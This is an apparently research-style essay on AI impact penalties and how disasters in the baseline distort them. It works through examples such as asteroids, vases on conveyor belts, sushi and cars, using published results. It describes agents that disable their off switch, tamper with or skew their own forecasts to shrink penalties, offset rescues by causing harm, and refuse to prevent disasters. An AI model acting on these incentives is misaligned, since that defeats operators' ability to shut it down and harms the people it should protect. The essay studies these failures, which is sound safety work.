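With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 0.05$, this is about 17%. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) explains why the formula looks like ordinary discounting. If an agent faces a known, constant rate of risk $\lambda$, its chance of surviving to time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which has the same form as $\gamma^t$. A 5% risk per step therefore turns a discount factor of 0.99 into one of about 0.94, and shortens the agent's effective horizon from about 100 steps to about 17. The paper presents discounting as a way to make a policy robust to risks it didn't meet in training.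 In an impact penalty, the same discounting makes the agent less careful about the lasting effects of its actions.

Uncertainty about the risk weakens the effect. Fedus and colleagues use a 1998 result by Sozou. If the agent doesn't know the rate of risk, and its beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with average $k$, its chance of surviving to time $t$ is $1/(1+kt)$. With a known rate of 0.05, the world has a 0.7% chance of lasting a hundred steps. With an unknown rate that averages 0.05, the chance is 17%. The uncertain agent therefore gets about 25 times the penalty for a harm that appears after a hundred steps, because it can't rule out that the world is fairly safe.

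### Measures that count the agent's options

These formulas hold the deviation constant until the disaster strikes. With relative reachability and attainable utility, the deviation usually shrinks before then, because both measures depend on what the agent could still do, and the agent has less and less time left.

When a disaster is coming at time $T$, undiscounted reachability becomes the chance of getting to a state before $T$. One step before $T$, the robot in the room with the vase can reach only the squares next to it. Breaking the vase then makes only a handful of states unreachable, whereas breaking it earlier would have made half the states in the room unreachable.

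Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method works much like relative reachability. It rewards the agent for staying able to reach possible later goals, but only those that an imaginary second agent, starting from the baseline state, could reach too. In a deterministic world, the credit for goal $i$ is

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))},$$

where $N_i(s)$ and $N_i(s')$ are the numbers of steps to the goal from the actual state and from the baseline state. The second agent is there to prevent interference. But if a goal takes more steps than remain before the disaster, the second agent never reaches it, and the first loses nothing by making it impossible. With ten steps left, the agent still has a reason to keep a vase that somebody might put flowers in three steps from now. It has no reason to keep a seed bank.

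Krakovna and colleagues also read $\gamma$ as the chance that the current task continues for another step. In their method, damage starts to matter when the current task ends, because the next task begins in the same room. The same discount factor can also describe the ending in the disaster model, after which the damage no longer matters.

For attainable utility, take one auxiliary goal that pays 1 per step for as long as the vase is whole, with $\gamma = 0.99$ throughout. In a world that lasts, breaking the vase lowers the best achievable score by 100. With $n$ steps left, it lowers the score by $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9.6 for ten steps. An inaction rollout then averages this loss over the remaining steps, during which it keeps falling, and adds zeros for every step after the disaster. The fraction that survives is

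$$1-\gamma^n - n(1-\gamma)\gamma^n.$$

| Steps until the disaster | Penalty left if the deviation stays constant | Penalty left for attainable utility with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 27% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% |

With ten steps left, the vase is practically free to break. Near a disaster, the rollouts therefore weaken the penalty even on immediate harm.

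### What scaling changes

The version of attainable utility in *Conservative Agency* divides the penalty by the total score attainable after a no-op. Write $Q_i(s,a)$ for the best discounted score on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ for the no-op. The agent then loses

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

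The denominator, which Turner and colleagues call the scale and require to be positive, offsets part of the disaster effect. Suppose an agent can use a machine to earn 1 per step on an auxiliary goal, and an act damages the machine so that the agent can earn only half as much. In a world that lasts, the agent loses 50 out of 100. Ten steps before a disaster, it loses 4.8 out of 9.6. Both ratios are one half, so the penalty is $0.5\lambda$ either way.

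Scaling helps much less with late harm. If the damage appears only after a disaster that is sure to happen, the numerator is zero and so is the penalty. If the disaster is merely likely, scaling restores part of the penalty. Suppose the act destroys the machine from the eleventh step on, and there is a 99% chance that a disaster strikes first. The agent would lose 90.4 out of 100 in a safe world, but here it expects to lose 0.9 out of 10.5. The penalty is about a tenth of what it would be in the safe world, compared with a hundredth without scaling.

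Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) dropped the scale in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* and averaged the differences over the auxiliary goals. This seems to have done no harm in a world without disasters. They trained agents in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life in which the agent moves among living patterns of cells. On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, an agent with a single auxiliary goal earned 111% of the reward of an unpenalised agent and caused 39% of the side effects. But without the scale, damaging the machine ten steps before a disaster incurs about a tenth of the penalty it would in a safe world.

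The side-effect score in SafeLife has the same flaw. It compares the green patterns at the end of an episode with those that would be there if the world had developed naturally. Disturbing a green pattern usually adds about 4 to the score. But if the pattern would have died out before the end of the episode, destroying it early adds nothing.

Every episode in the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency* ended within twenty steps, whatever the agent did. But the agents didn't observe the time step, so the values they learned couldn't fall as the end approached. The results therefore don't show how an agent with such a penalty behaves when it knows the end is near.

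One variant of the penalty does even worse near a disaster. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes a penalty on the change in deviation since the previous step. Over a whole episode, the total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. If the asteroid has landed by then, the total is zero, because the drop in deviation when it lands cancels the penalty the agent received for breaking the vase.

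### Measures without a discount

Armstrong and Levinstein's measures of impact have no discount factor, so the penalty for a lasting harm doesn't shrink step by step as the disaster approaches. It depends instead on the date each measure uses to assess the world.

The list of billions of coarse variables can include readings from any time. If the agent's act predictably changes even one reading taken before the disaster, the probabilities of the affected descriptions change greatly, and the penalty is close to its maximum of 1 whether or not a disaster follows. This measure is stricter than the discounted ones, but it doesn't help with harm that appears only after the time of the disaster. Whether the agent is on or off then matters only in worlds that escape the disaster. Those worlds have a total probability of $1-p$, so the penalty can't exceed $1-p$, which is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

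A second measure asks how important it is to know whether the AI was on. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a large set of utility functions, meant to include whatever people might care about, and $\mathcal{F}$ a large set of facts that could hold with the AI on or off. The penalty is

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\, \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup \neg X)\big|.$$

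Because the maximum runs over every set of facts $\mathcal{S}$, this measure, unlike the others, counts harm in full even when disaster is almost certain. One of the facts might be that the asteroid misses without any intervention. Given that fact, the victims of a Ponzi scheme survive and lose their savings, so the penalty includes their entire loss. The harm would go uncounted only if the disaster had a probability of exactly 1.

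But the same feature can ruin the asteroid design. Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ also contains the fact that somebody has typed the correct y-coordinate into the laser. Given that fact, Alice's correct x-coordinate would save the Earth, which is an enormous impact, so she refuses to give it. The designers would have to include the fact that the asteroid misses naturally and leave out the fact that the y-coordinate is correct. More generally, taking the maximum over unlikely facts can make a harmless act count as high-impact, because almost any act would have a huge effect under some strange enough circumstance.

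The remaining measure treats an effect as small if nobody could detect it later. Armstrong and Levinstein take a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, and ask how much of its data an ideal reasoner would need to be fairly sure whether the AI had been on. The more data the reasoner needs, the lower the impact. Their example is a person in nineteenth-century London who left no record and therefore probably had a very low impact.

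A disaster before the chosen date also destroys records, including records of harm that people suffered for years. By this test, a man who robbed his neighbours in Pompeii the day before Vesuvius erupted had almost no impact. An ideal reasoner might still find some trace in the ruins, and Armstrong and Levinstein accept that one with access to all the data might always detect the AI. But the agent's penalty would then depend on how well its traces survived the disaster, which has little to do with how much harm the agent did.

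### When ignoring the harm is a mistake

A penalty of zero accurately measures impact if the disaster is certain and the harm never occurs. If a flood is going to carry away an empty house tonight, burning the furniture this afternoon deprives nobody of its use tomorrow. Marklund and colleagues note that work on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance.

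The reduced penalty is an error when the designers have stipulated a disaster they don't expect. Alice evaluates her actions as if the laser were going to miss. If the laser has a 95% chance of working, a late harm of size 100 has an expected size of 95, but her penalty for it is zero.

Forecasts can also be wrong by accident. The agent may be too sure that the asteroid will hit, or it may be right about the impact but wrong about how much will be left. The model treats $z$ as a single state where the agent's earlier actions make no difference, but real disasters have survivors. If an agent empties a grain store because it expects an asteroid to kill everyone, and one person in twenty lives through it, the empty store may be the worst thing that happens to the survivors. The early experiments couldn't reveal such errors because Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of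 what follows from doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models.

Sometimes the agent's task is to prevent the disaster. Suppose an asteroid is due in fifty steps and the agent needs forty to deflect it. On step three the agent drains a reservoir to cool its equipment, and this will cause a drought after the asteroid is due. In the inaction rollout, the agent stops working right after step three, so the asteroid hits, the drought never comes, and draining the reservoir incurs no penalty. In reality the agent goes on to deflect the asteroid, and the drought comes.

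Later steps don't add a penalty for the drought either. On the step that deflects the asteroid, the comparison is with a ruined world, and a living world with a drought is no loss relative to that. A truncated penalty therefore adds nothing for the drought. An absolute penalty can even be smaller with the drought than without it, because the drought makes the saved world a little more like the ruined one. In *(In)action rollouts*, a post about agents that build other agents to get around a penalty, Armstrong identified the underlying weakness: apart from the present state, the penalty depends entirely on what the agent would do in situations it will never be in.

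Finally, people may suffer before the disaster. The formula for lasting harm counts ten steps of harm as a tenth of the full amount. That is reasonable for a missing vase, since its owner misses it for a shorter time, but much less so for a person with ten days to live. An agent that locks her up for those ten days takes all the time she has left, yet the formula gives nearly the same small fraction. The scaled version of attainable utility comes closer to the right answer because it measures a loss as a share of what remains, though it counts the agent's options and not hers. Measures taken only at a date after the disaster leave out her suffering.

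### Whether a gloomier forecast pays

The penalty on late harm is $\beta(1-p)D$, where the probability of disaster, $p$, comes from the agent's own forecast. With $D = 100$ and $\beta = 1$, raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the penalty from 10 to 1, so the agent may have a reason to forecast disaster.

Armstrong and Levinstein discuss the general form of this problem. The AI calculates their penalty with its own probability module, and they ask what happens if the AI modifies the module. They aren't fully reassured by the reply that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its future versions are committed to it too. If the designers have in effect defined the module as "the output of that box over there", the AI can alter the box, and changing how it processes its inputs might have the same effect. Naiff and Goel set the problem aside by assuming that the agent doesn't tamper with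 its own model of the world. They compare this kind of tampering to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward.

Whether an agent benefits from making its forecasts more pessimistic depends on what it is trying to achieve. If it judges the change by its present forecasts, it gains nothing, because it still expects the late harm to happen one time in ten. If it only wants the penalty calculation to produce a smaller number, more pessimistic forecasts help immediately. Training could also make the forecasts more pessimistic without the agent intending it. If the reward that shapes its choices also shapes its forecasts, pessimistic forecasts receive more reward and training reinforces them. Training the forecasts separately, on accuracy alone, would remove this pressure. An agent that expects the world to end also expects no reward afterwards, so pessimistic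 forecasts most benefit agents whose tasks finish early.

An honest forecaster doesn't gain by avoiding evidence. Suppose an act has a gain of 2 and a late harm of 100, and the asteroid has a 0.99 probability of hitting. If the agent acts without checking, it expects $2 - 0.01 \times 100 = 1$. Now suppose it can first find out for certain whether the asteroid will hit, without reducing its gain. If the asteroid will hit, the agent acts and gets 2 with no penalty. If not, it doesn't act and gets 0. Checking first is therefore worth $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$ on average, compared with 1 for acting without checking.

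The baseline also affects whether the agent benefits from a false alarm. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty depends on the forecast at the time of the action. If the asteroid then misses and the savers lose their money, that loss is already part of the baseline, so the agent never receives the rest of the penalty. With the ordinary inaction baseline, an agent that revises the baseline when the asteroid misses is penalized for the savers' loss from the moment it occurs.

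## Why the same penalty discourages preventing the disaster

When the baseline ends in disaster, an impact penalty does little to discourage late harm and also strongly discourages preventing the disaster. If an agent stops the disaster, everything that survives counts as a deviation from the baseline, so a rescue is about the largest impact an agent can have. This is why a single low-impact AI refuses to help with the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that people want low *negative* impact rather than low impact as such. People use a neutral measure because they can't define the negative effects in advance.

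### A rescue in numbers

Suppose we describe the state of the world with one number, $v$, which is 1,000 now and will be 0 once an asteroid hits. The agent can deflect the asteroid, but nobody does in the inaction baseline, so the baseline value $b$ is 0. The absolute measure is $|b - v|$, and the truncated measure is $\max(b - v,\, 0)$.

| What the agent does | Value of the world afterwards | Absolute measure | Truncated measure |
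|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the asteroid hit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deflects it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Deflects it, then ruins half of what it saved | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Deflects it, then ruins everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the absolute measure, the agent deflects the asteroid only for a reward of more than $1{,}000\beta$. Suppose the designers offer $1{,}100\beta$, and the agent receives it as soon as the asteroid turns away. The penalty alone then gives the agent a motive to do harm. It keeps $100\beta$ if it stops there, $600\beta$ if it ruins half the world, and the whole $1{,}100\beta$ if it ruins everything.

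With the truncated measure, the agent deflects the asteroid for any reward, however small, and doing harm later neither lowers nor raises its penalty. An agent with no further use for the world will therefore leave it alone, but one that wants the land can take it without penalty. If the asteroid would have left survivors and buildings worth 50, the truncated penalty begins only after the agent has reduced the world's value from 1,000 to 50.

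This exemption doesn't cover all damage, because relative reachability and attainable utility compare the two worlds one state or goal at a time. Suppose there is also a base on Mars, worth 50, which the asteroid doesn't threaten. An agent that saves the Earth and wrecks the base gets a truncated penalty of $50\beta$ and an absolute one of $1{,}050\beta$. If the designers truncated the total instead, the gain of 1,000 would outweigh the loss of 50 and the penalty would be zero.

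In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue that the problem with measures like the absolute one is their symmetry. If the distance between a world with some event and a world without it is the same in both directions, the agent gets the same penalty for preventing the event as for causing it. It is penalized as much for steering an asteroid away from a doomed planet as for steering one into a safe planet. Krakovna and colleagues want irreversible effects to carry a larger penalty than reversible ones, and preventing an irreversible event is often reversible. For example, if the agent saves a vase today, someone can still break it tomorrow.

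The truncated and absolute versions of relative reachability can give very different penalties for the same rescue. Suppose a world has 1,000 states, and from the ruined state $z$ the agent can reach only $z$. After a successful rescue, it can reach the other 999 states but can't bring the asteroid back. Without discounting, the truncated version counts one lost state, a deviation of 0.001. The absolute version also counts the 999 states gained, which raises the deviation to 1, the highest possible value. The cruder unreachability measure also gives 1, even though it ignores gains, because it depends only on whether the agent can get back to $z$.

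An impact penalty also discourages smaller benefits. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. They would like the AI to do this, but the penalty encourages it not to.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

An agent is offsetting in the harmful sense when it undoes what it was rewarded for. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world to test for this. A vase rides on a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after every action, and the vase breaks when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, which it does by stepping into the vase's square. Each episode lasts 20 steps. The designers' hidden score is 50 if the vase is whole at the end of the episode and 0 if it is broken.

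Suppose the vase would otherwise break after step 5, and an intact vase counts as a deviation of 1 at every later step. An agent that saves the vase and leaves it intact gets $50 - 15\beta$. An agent that saves the vase and then puts it back, so that the vase breaks after step 7, gets $50 - 2\beta$. The second plan scores higher for any positive weight $\beta$.

One simple, symmetric penalty in the original experiments added up the differences between the actual and baseline coordinates of the agent and the object. With the inaction baseline and a low penalty weight, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. With a high weight, it never touched the vase. The vase broke in both cases, so tuning the weight only changed how the agent failed. All the agents with a starting-state baseline kept the vase whole, because it is whole in that baseline.

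A revised version of the paper covered more measures. The agents used tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries as it acts. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues repeated every run with 20 random seeds and chose the penalty weight by grid search.

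With the inaction baseline, agents under the discounted measures put the vase back on the belt, while those under undiscounted unreachability or undiscounted relative reachability did not. An agent that has saved the vase can still return it to the belt, so the state with the broken vase remains reachable. Without discounting, the rescue therefore incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. With discounting, a state that is several steps away counts as partly unreachable, so the agent incurs a small penalty at every step until it puts the vase back.

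The undiscounted measures thus passed because the agent could still have broken the vase, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat rescues that nobody can reverse. Truncated relative reachability would give such a rescue almost no penalty, as in the example with 1,000 states, whereas unreachability would give it the maximum penalty.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back, because one step after the rescue the vase is safe in the baseline too. But it doesn't stop an agent from planning the reversal in advance. Suppose an agent earns a reward for curing a patient who would otherwise die in a month. A drug that cures her and then kills her at the end of the month changes the forecast less than a lasting cure does, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

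Designers can't simply forbid agents to undo things, because undoing an earlier action is sometimes what people want. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door behind it. Closing the door undoes an earlier action, but opening it was only a means of getting to the shop. In the belt example, keeping the vase whole was the purpose of taking it off the belt. A measure of distance from the baseline doesn't distinguish between these cases.

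Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing the distinction with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would have to leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal, and could undo the rest. This works well for the vase but less well for the asteroid, because everything that later happens on Earth follows from the deflection. If the agent drained a reservoir along the way, the resulting drought would be among the consequences of the rescue, and the rule, read literally, would forbid the agent to relieve it.

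### A diner's sushi

If the penalty discourages rescue, designers might want one that encourages agents to prevent irreversible events. The Sushi environment shows how that can go wrong. Its original version is the same grid world as before, except that the belt carries a dish of sushi instead of a vase, and a person at the end eats it. The agent takes the dish off the belt with the same step that saves the vase, but here that step deprives the person of lunch. The only difference that matters to the agent is that it earns no reward for doing so.

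Agents with a starting-state baseline interfered by taking the sushi, because eating it is irreversible and the dish was full at the start. Agents with an inaction baseline generally left it alone. In the revised experiments, the unreachability measure was the one exception among those with a starting-state baseline. Its agent left the sushi alone, but only because it couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so its penalty stayed at the maximum and gave it no reason to take the food. A similar penalty in the original experiments, based on how well the agent could return to its starting state, did lead the agent to take the sushi.

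Undiscounted relative reachability with an inaction baseline had a small fault in the original version. In a few episodes, the agent accidentally pushed the sushi off the belt and didn't put it back. The baseline state was still reachable after the accident, so the agent had no loss to recover by putting the sushi back.

Krakovna and colleagues later defined an incentive to interfere precisely. They set the task reward to zero everywhere, leaving only the auxiliary reward for avoiding side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if, starting from the initial state, some policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy does.

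Their smallest example has two states. The agent starts in $x_0$. Doing nothing takes it to $x_1$, from which it can never return, while another action keeps it in $x_0$. The auxiliary reward depends on how well the agent could carry out a future task, which is to reach $x_0$ with probability $F(0)$ or $x_1$ with probability $F(1)$. With no baseline to filter these tasks, staying put is better whenever

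$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this holds even if the task in $x_0$ is only slightly more than a hundredth as likely as the one in $x_1$. The agent stays to keep its options open.

This is meddling if $x_1$ is a meal that somebody has eaten, but if $x_1$ is a ruined planet, the same incentive would lead the agent to save the world. The definition counts that as interference too, unless saving the world is the agent's task. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method with a baseline policy removes the incentive in any deterministic world. In their Sushi tests, the exact version interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with one. When a neural network estimated the values, the rates were 0.64 without a baseline and 0.05 with one. But the proof also means that an agent gains nothing from this auxiliary reward by preventing a disaster, so any reason to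 prevent one has to come from the task reward.

The comparison is harder when events depend on chance. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should let that happen, and it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. They conclude that the comparison should hold chance events fixed, so that the person knocks over the vase in both worlds or in neither.

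The same choice greatly affects how a truncated penalty treats rescue. Suppose the asteroid has a 90% chance of hitting, so that the baseline world is worth 100 on average. The agent deflects the asteroid and then ruins half the Earth, leaving a world worth 500. This is a gain of 400 over the average, so the penalty is zero. If the designers instead compare case by case, the agent is penalized for destroying 500 in the tenth of cases where the asteroid would have missed anyway, and the expected penalty is $50\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a case-by-case comparison outside a simulator, where a programmer can replay the same random numbers.

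### The off switch

The case for truncated measures is weaker when the approaching disaster is the agent's own shutdown. If the measure tracks the agent's own options, shutdown, like the asteroid, reduces every value in the baseline to zero, so preventing it counts only as a gain and isn't penalized. This is why Krakovna and colleagues' agents disabled their off switch under the truncated measures. A designer who chooses truncation so that the agent may prevent disasters also allows it to prevent its own shutdown.

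Turner and colleagues tested similar combinations in small grid worlds. In one, the agent earns a reward of 1 for saving a vase from a conveyor belt. In another, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, but a switch turns it off after two steps unless it disables the switch. In a third, a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent should let the pallet pass. The penalties below are all variants of attainable utility except relative reachability. The results are for the planning agents.

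| Baseline and measure | Leaves the saved vase safe | Accepts shutdown | Lets the pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, absolute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, truncated | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction, absolute | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state, absolute | Yes | No | No |
| Inaction, truncated (relative reachability) | No | No | Yes |

The agent in the top row both rescues the vase and accepts shutdown, but that doesn't show it would prevent a disaster. Losing a vase takes away only a small part of what an agent can do, so the penalty for saving it was small enough for a reward of 1 to outweigh. A disaster that would destroy everything is much closer to the shutdown case, so the penalty for preventing it would be much larger.

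Suppose an agent has one auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and an asteroid will hit in ten steps unless the agent deflects it now. The best score on that goal is about 9.6 after a no-op and 100 after a deflection. With Turner and colleagues' scaling, the penalty for deflecting the asteroid is $\lambda \times 90.4/9.6$, or about $9.5\lambda$. Destroying everything the agent could use for the goal incurs a penalty of at most $\lambda$. The scaling that preserves the penalty on immediate harm just before a disaster also makes the penalty on preventing the disaster much larger. The calculation is the same for an off switch that will shut the agent down in ten steps unless the agent disables it now.

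Designers can separate the two cases by rewarding the agent for the deflection but not for disabling the off switch. The reward has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for the deflection, though, and the agent can't deflect anything once it is off. If its operators try to shut it down before it finishes, the same reward may also outweigh the penalty for disabling the switch.

Without rollouts, an agent can avoid the penalty for rescue by starting early. While it still has time to deflect the asteroid on the next step, its best score after a no-op already includes that later deflection, so deflecting it now changes the score very little. An agent can disable an off switch early with little penalty for the same reason, and rollouts prevent this in both cases.

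### Paying for the vase to stay whole

Vika proposes to fix harmful offsetting by changing the task reward and keeping the inaction baseline. Instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt, the agent would earn 1 at every step on which the vase is whole and nothing once it is broken. She argues that designers cannot be expected to list everything an agent should avoid in the reward function, but can reasonably be asked to specify the purpose of the task, because that is part of what the agent should do.

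In the 20-step example, an agent that keeps the vase whole now gets $20 - 15\beta$. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks after step 7, it gets $7 - 2\beta$. Keeping the vase whole is better whenever $\beta$ is below 1, which means the agent earns more per step from a whole vase than it loses to the penalty.

A reward for saving the Earth is harder to design than one for saving a vase. Suppose the agent receives a reward of $1{,}100\beta$ per step for as long as the asteroid hasn't hit. With an absolute measure, its reward after the penalty is $100\beta$ per step if it leaves the saved world alone and $600\beta$ if it ruins half, so it still has the incentive that the new reward was meant to remove. To remove it, the designers would have to reduce the reward by at least $500\beta$ when half the world is gone, and by a suitable amount for every smaller loss. They would then need a full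 list of valuable things, which an impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues observe that rewarding every consequence of a task is impossible in all but simple tasks.

They raise three further objections. One is that the states after the task is complete can have bad side effects, and a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be high enough to make it pursue those states anyway. For example, an agent that is rewarded for every minute the vase is whole might lock everyone out of the room. Locking the door incurs a penalty, but the reward may outweigh it because the designer deliberately made the reward large.

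Another objection is that many tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant, have no final state to reward, and the agent instead earns reward as it goes along. The objection matters less for a one-off rescue, where it is fairly clear when the asteroid has missed, than for an agent that has to keep watching for new asteroids.

The remaining objection is that an agent rewarded at every step loses reward when somebody switches it off, even though the vase would be safe without it. An agent rewarded only once has nothing more to gain from the task after saving the vase. A truncated penalty does not restrain the agent that is rewarded at every step. An absolute penalty does, but the reward counteracts the penalty for as long as the agent runs.

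Vika also offers a fallback for designers who can't write such a reward. Whenever the agent receives its task reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state of the world. After a successful deflection, the baseline is the saved Earth, so ruining half of it incurs a penalty of $500\beta$ under either measure. This deals with later harm better than the per-step reward does, and the designers don't have to list what is valuable. But it doesn't reduce the absolute penalty for the rescue itself, which the agent incurs before or at the reset. Harm already under way at the reset, such as the coming drought, also becomes part of the new baseline.

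The fallback depends on Vika's assumption that the agent receives no small rewards for progress along the way. If the designers rewarded it for pointing the laser in roughly the right direction, the baseline would reset while the asteroid was still approaching and would again include the disaster.

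## Disasters that follow from the agent's own inaction or earlier actions

Some disasters, unlike an asteroid strike, happen in the baseline only because the agent does nothing there. This occurs when the agent's steady effort keeps a situation safe, or when the agent has started something that it will later have to stop.

### Coffee on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If at any point the agent does nothing, the car goes straight and crashes at the next bend. The stepwise inaction baseline compares every action with doing nothing, so the comparison always includes a crash. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have ruined the seats anyway.

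The agent still incurs the penalty for the steps before the crash. If the disaster is $n$ steps away, a lasting harm incurs a fraction $1-\gamma^n$ of its usual penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a stain made two steps before a bend incurs 2% of the usual penalty. On a straight stretch, where an unattended car might take thirty steps to drift off the road, the same stain incurs 26%. The agent therefore has less reason to be careful on more dangerous parts of the road.

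The penalty also misses harms more serious than spilled coffee. If the agent swerves so hard that a passenger breaks her arm, the penalty misses the injury because it compares the outcome with a crash that might have killed her. But if the agent forces a cyclist behind the car into a ditch, his injury counts in full because the crash would have spared him.

A forecast that an asteroid will hit may well come true. On the winding road, however, the agent forecasts a crash at every step and then steers round the bend. The penalty treats the crash as certain even though the agent's own plan makes it very unlikely. Better forecasting can't fix this, because the forecast is already correct about what would happen if the agent did nothing.

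An absolute measure also penalizes good driving heavily, because turning the wheel at each bend prevents a crash. The designers then have to reduce the weight $\beta$ until the agent is willing to drive at all, which also reduces the penalty for every other kind of damage.

Lindner and colleagues argue that doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but can be disastrous in any task that requires continuous control. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that requires a sequence of actions and would cause harm if suddenly interrupted. For a surgical robot, for example, doing nothing is harmless before the first incision but afterward leaves the patient to bleed to death, so the penalty compares whatever the robot does next with an outcome in which she dies.

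Doing nothing is also less well defined in the real world than in toy environments, which usually come with a no-op action, as Victoria Krakovna said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). A driving agent could do nothing by holding the wheel still, letting go of it or cutting the engine, and the car would crash at a different moment in each case. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

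### Taking over a moving car

The inaction baseline, in which the agent does nothing from the start, solves the coffee problem if the trip begins in a driveway. In the baseline, the car stays parked and its seats stay clean, so the agent receives the full penalty for the stain.

A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the starting state doesn't solve the problem if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, as Lindner and colleagues point out. The car is already moving, so it would crash within seconds, and the baseline contains a wreck for the rest of the trip. This is worse than the stepwise baseline in one way, because the crash now lies in the past and a stain made an hour later incurs no penalty at all. With an absolute measure, the agent is also penalized at every step because the car is still intact. Once it has collected its reward, it could end that penalty by crashing.

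The designers' choice between two versions of inaction usually makes only a slight difference, but at a handover it determines whether the baseline contains a disaster. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. In that world the human driver never hands over the wheel, so the car doesn't crash. Krakovna and colleagues' no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. By then the human has let go of the wheel, so the car crashes.

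Armstrong and Levinstein's version is therefore better for a handover. But it requires the designers to predict what people would have done without the agent, and it doesn't help if the driver was about to fall asleep. Krakovna and colleagues also note that representing a switched-off agent as a policy isn't straightforward when the environment doesn't specify a no-op action.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy, in which the AI harms neither its environment nor itself. Krakovna and colleagues want it only to filter out whatever the agent doesn't cause. The car example is a problem even on this second view, because a driver who takes the wheel and then stops steering has caused the crash. A baseline that includes the crash therefore filters out harm for which the agent would be responsible.

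### A red light on the way

An agent can also put a disaster into the baseline by its own earlier action. In an example from Vika, an agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward for reaching B. Once the car is moving, it keeps a constant speed unless the agent does something. The example has six states:

- In $s_0$, the car is standing at A, and doing nothing keeps it there.
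- In $s_1$, the car is moving towards a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing the road.
- If the agent does nothing in $s_1$, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian, which is $s_2$, and then continues to $s_3$.
- If the agent brakes in $s_1$, the car stops at the light, which is $s_4$. The agent can then accelerate again, which is $s_5$.

When the agent accelerates in $s_0$, the stepwise inaction baseline with inaction rollouts compares a rollout from the moving car, in which a pedestrian dies, with one from the parked car, in which nobody dies. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted death at this step, whether or not it later stops.

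In $s_1$, the collision has become the default. If the agent carries on, it matches the baseline, so it incurs no further penalty for killing the pedestrian. If it brakes, the pedestrian lives, which departs from the baseline. Vika says the agent would likely incur a penalty for stopping.

To put numbers on this, suppose that reaching B is worth 50 and that the death carries a total penalty of 30. Leave out discounting and the minor effects of moving a car. The agent's totals are then:

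| Baseline and measure | Runs the light | Stops, then drives on | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, absolute | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| Stepwise, truncated | 20 | 20, but later | 0 |
| Inaction, either measure | 20 | 50 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline and an absolute measure, the agent runs the light. With a truncated measure, the two ways of driving score the same, and even slight discounting of the reward makes the agent prefer to arrive sooner. No weight makes the agent set off and then stop at the light. If the penalty for the death is more than 50, the agent never leaves A, and if it is less, the agent runs over the pedestrian. With the inaction baseline, the agent stops at the light at any positive weight.

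Armstrong commented that the example shows the need for more semantic structure, meaning some information about what the changes are, because killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect it has set up, and that the deviation measure should be larger for a death than for a startled pigeon. This seems right but incomplete. The deviation measure in the table gives the death a large penalty, but the agent incurs that penalty at a step when no one is in danger yet.

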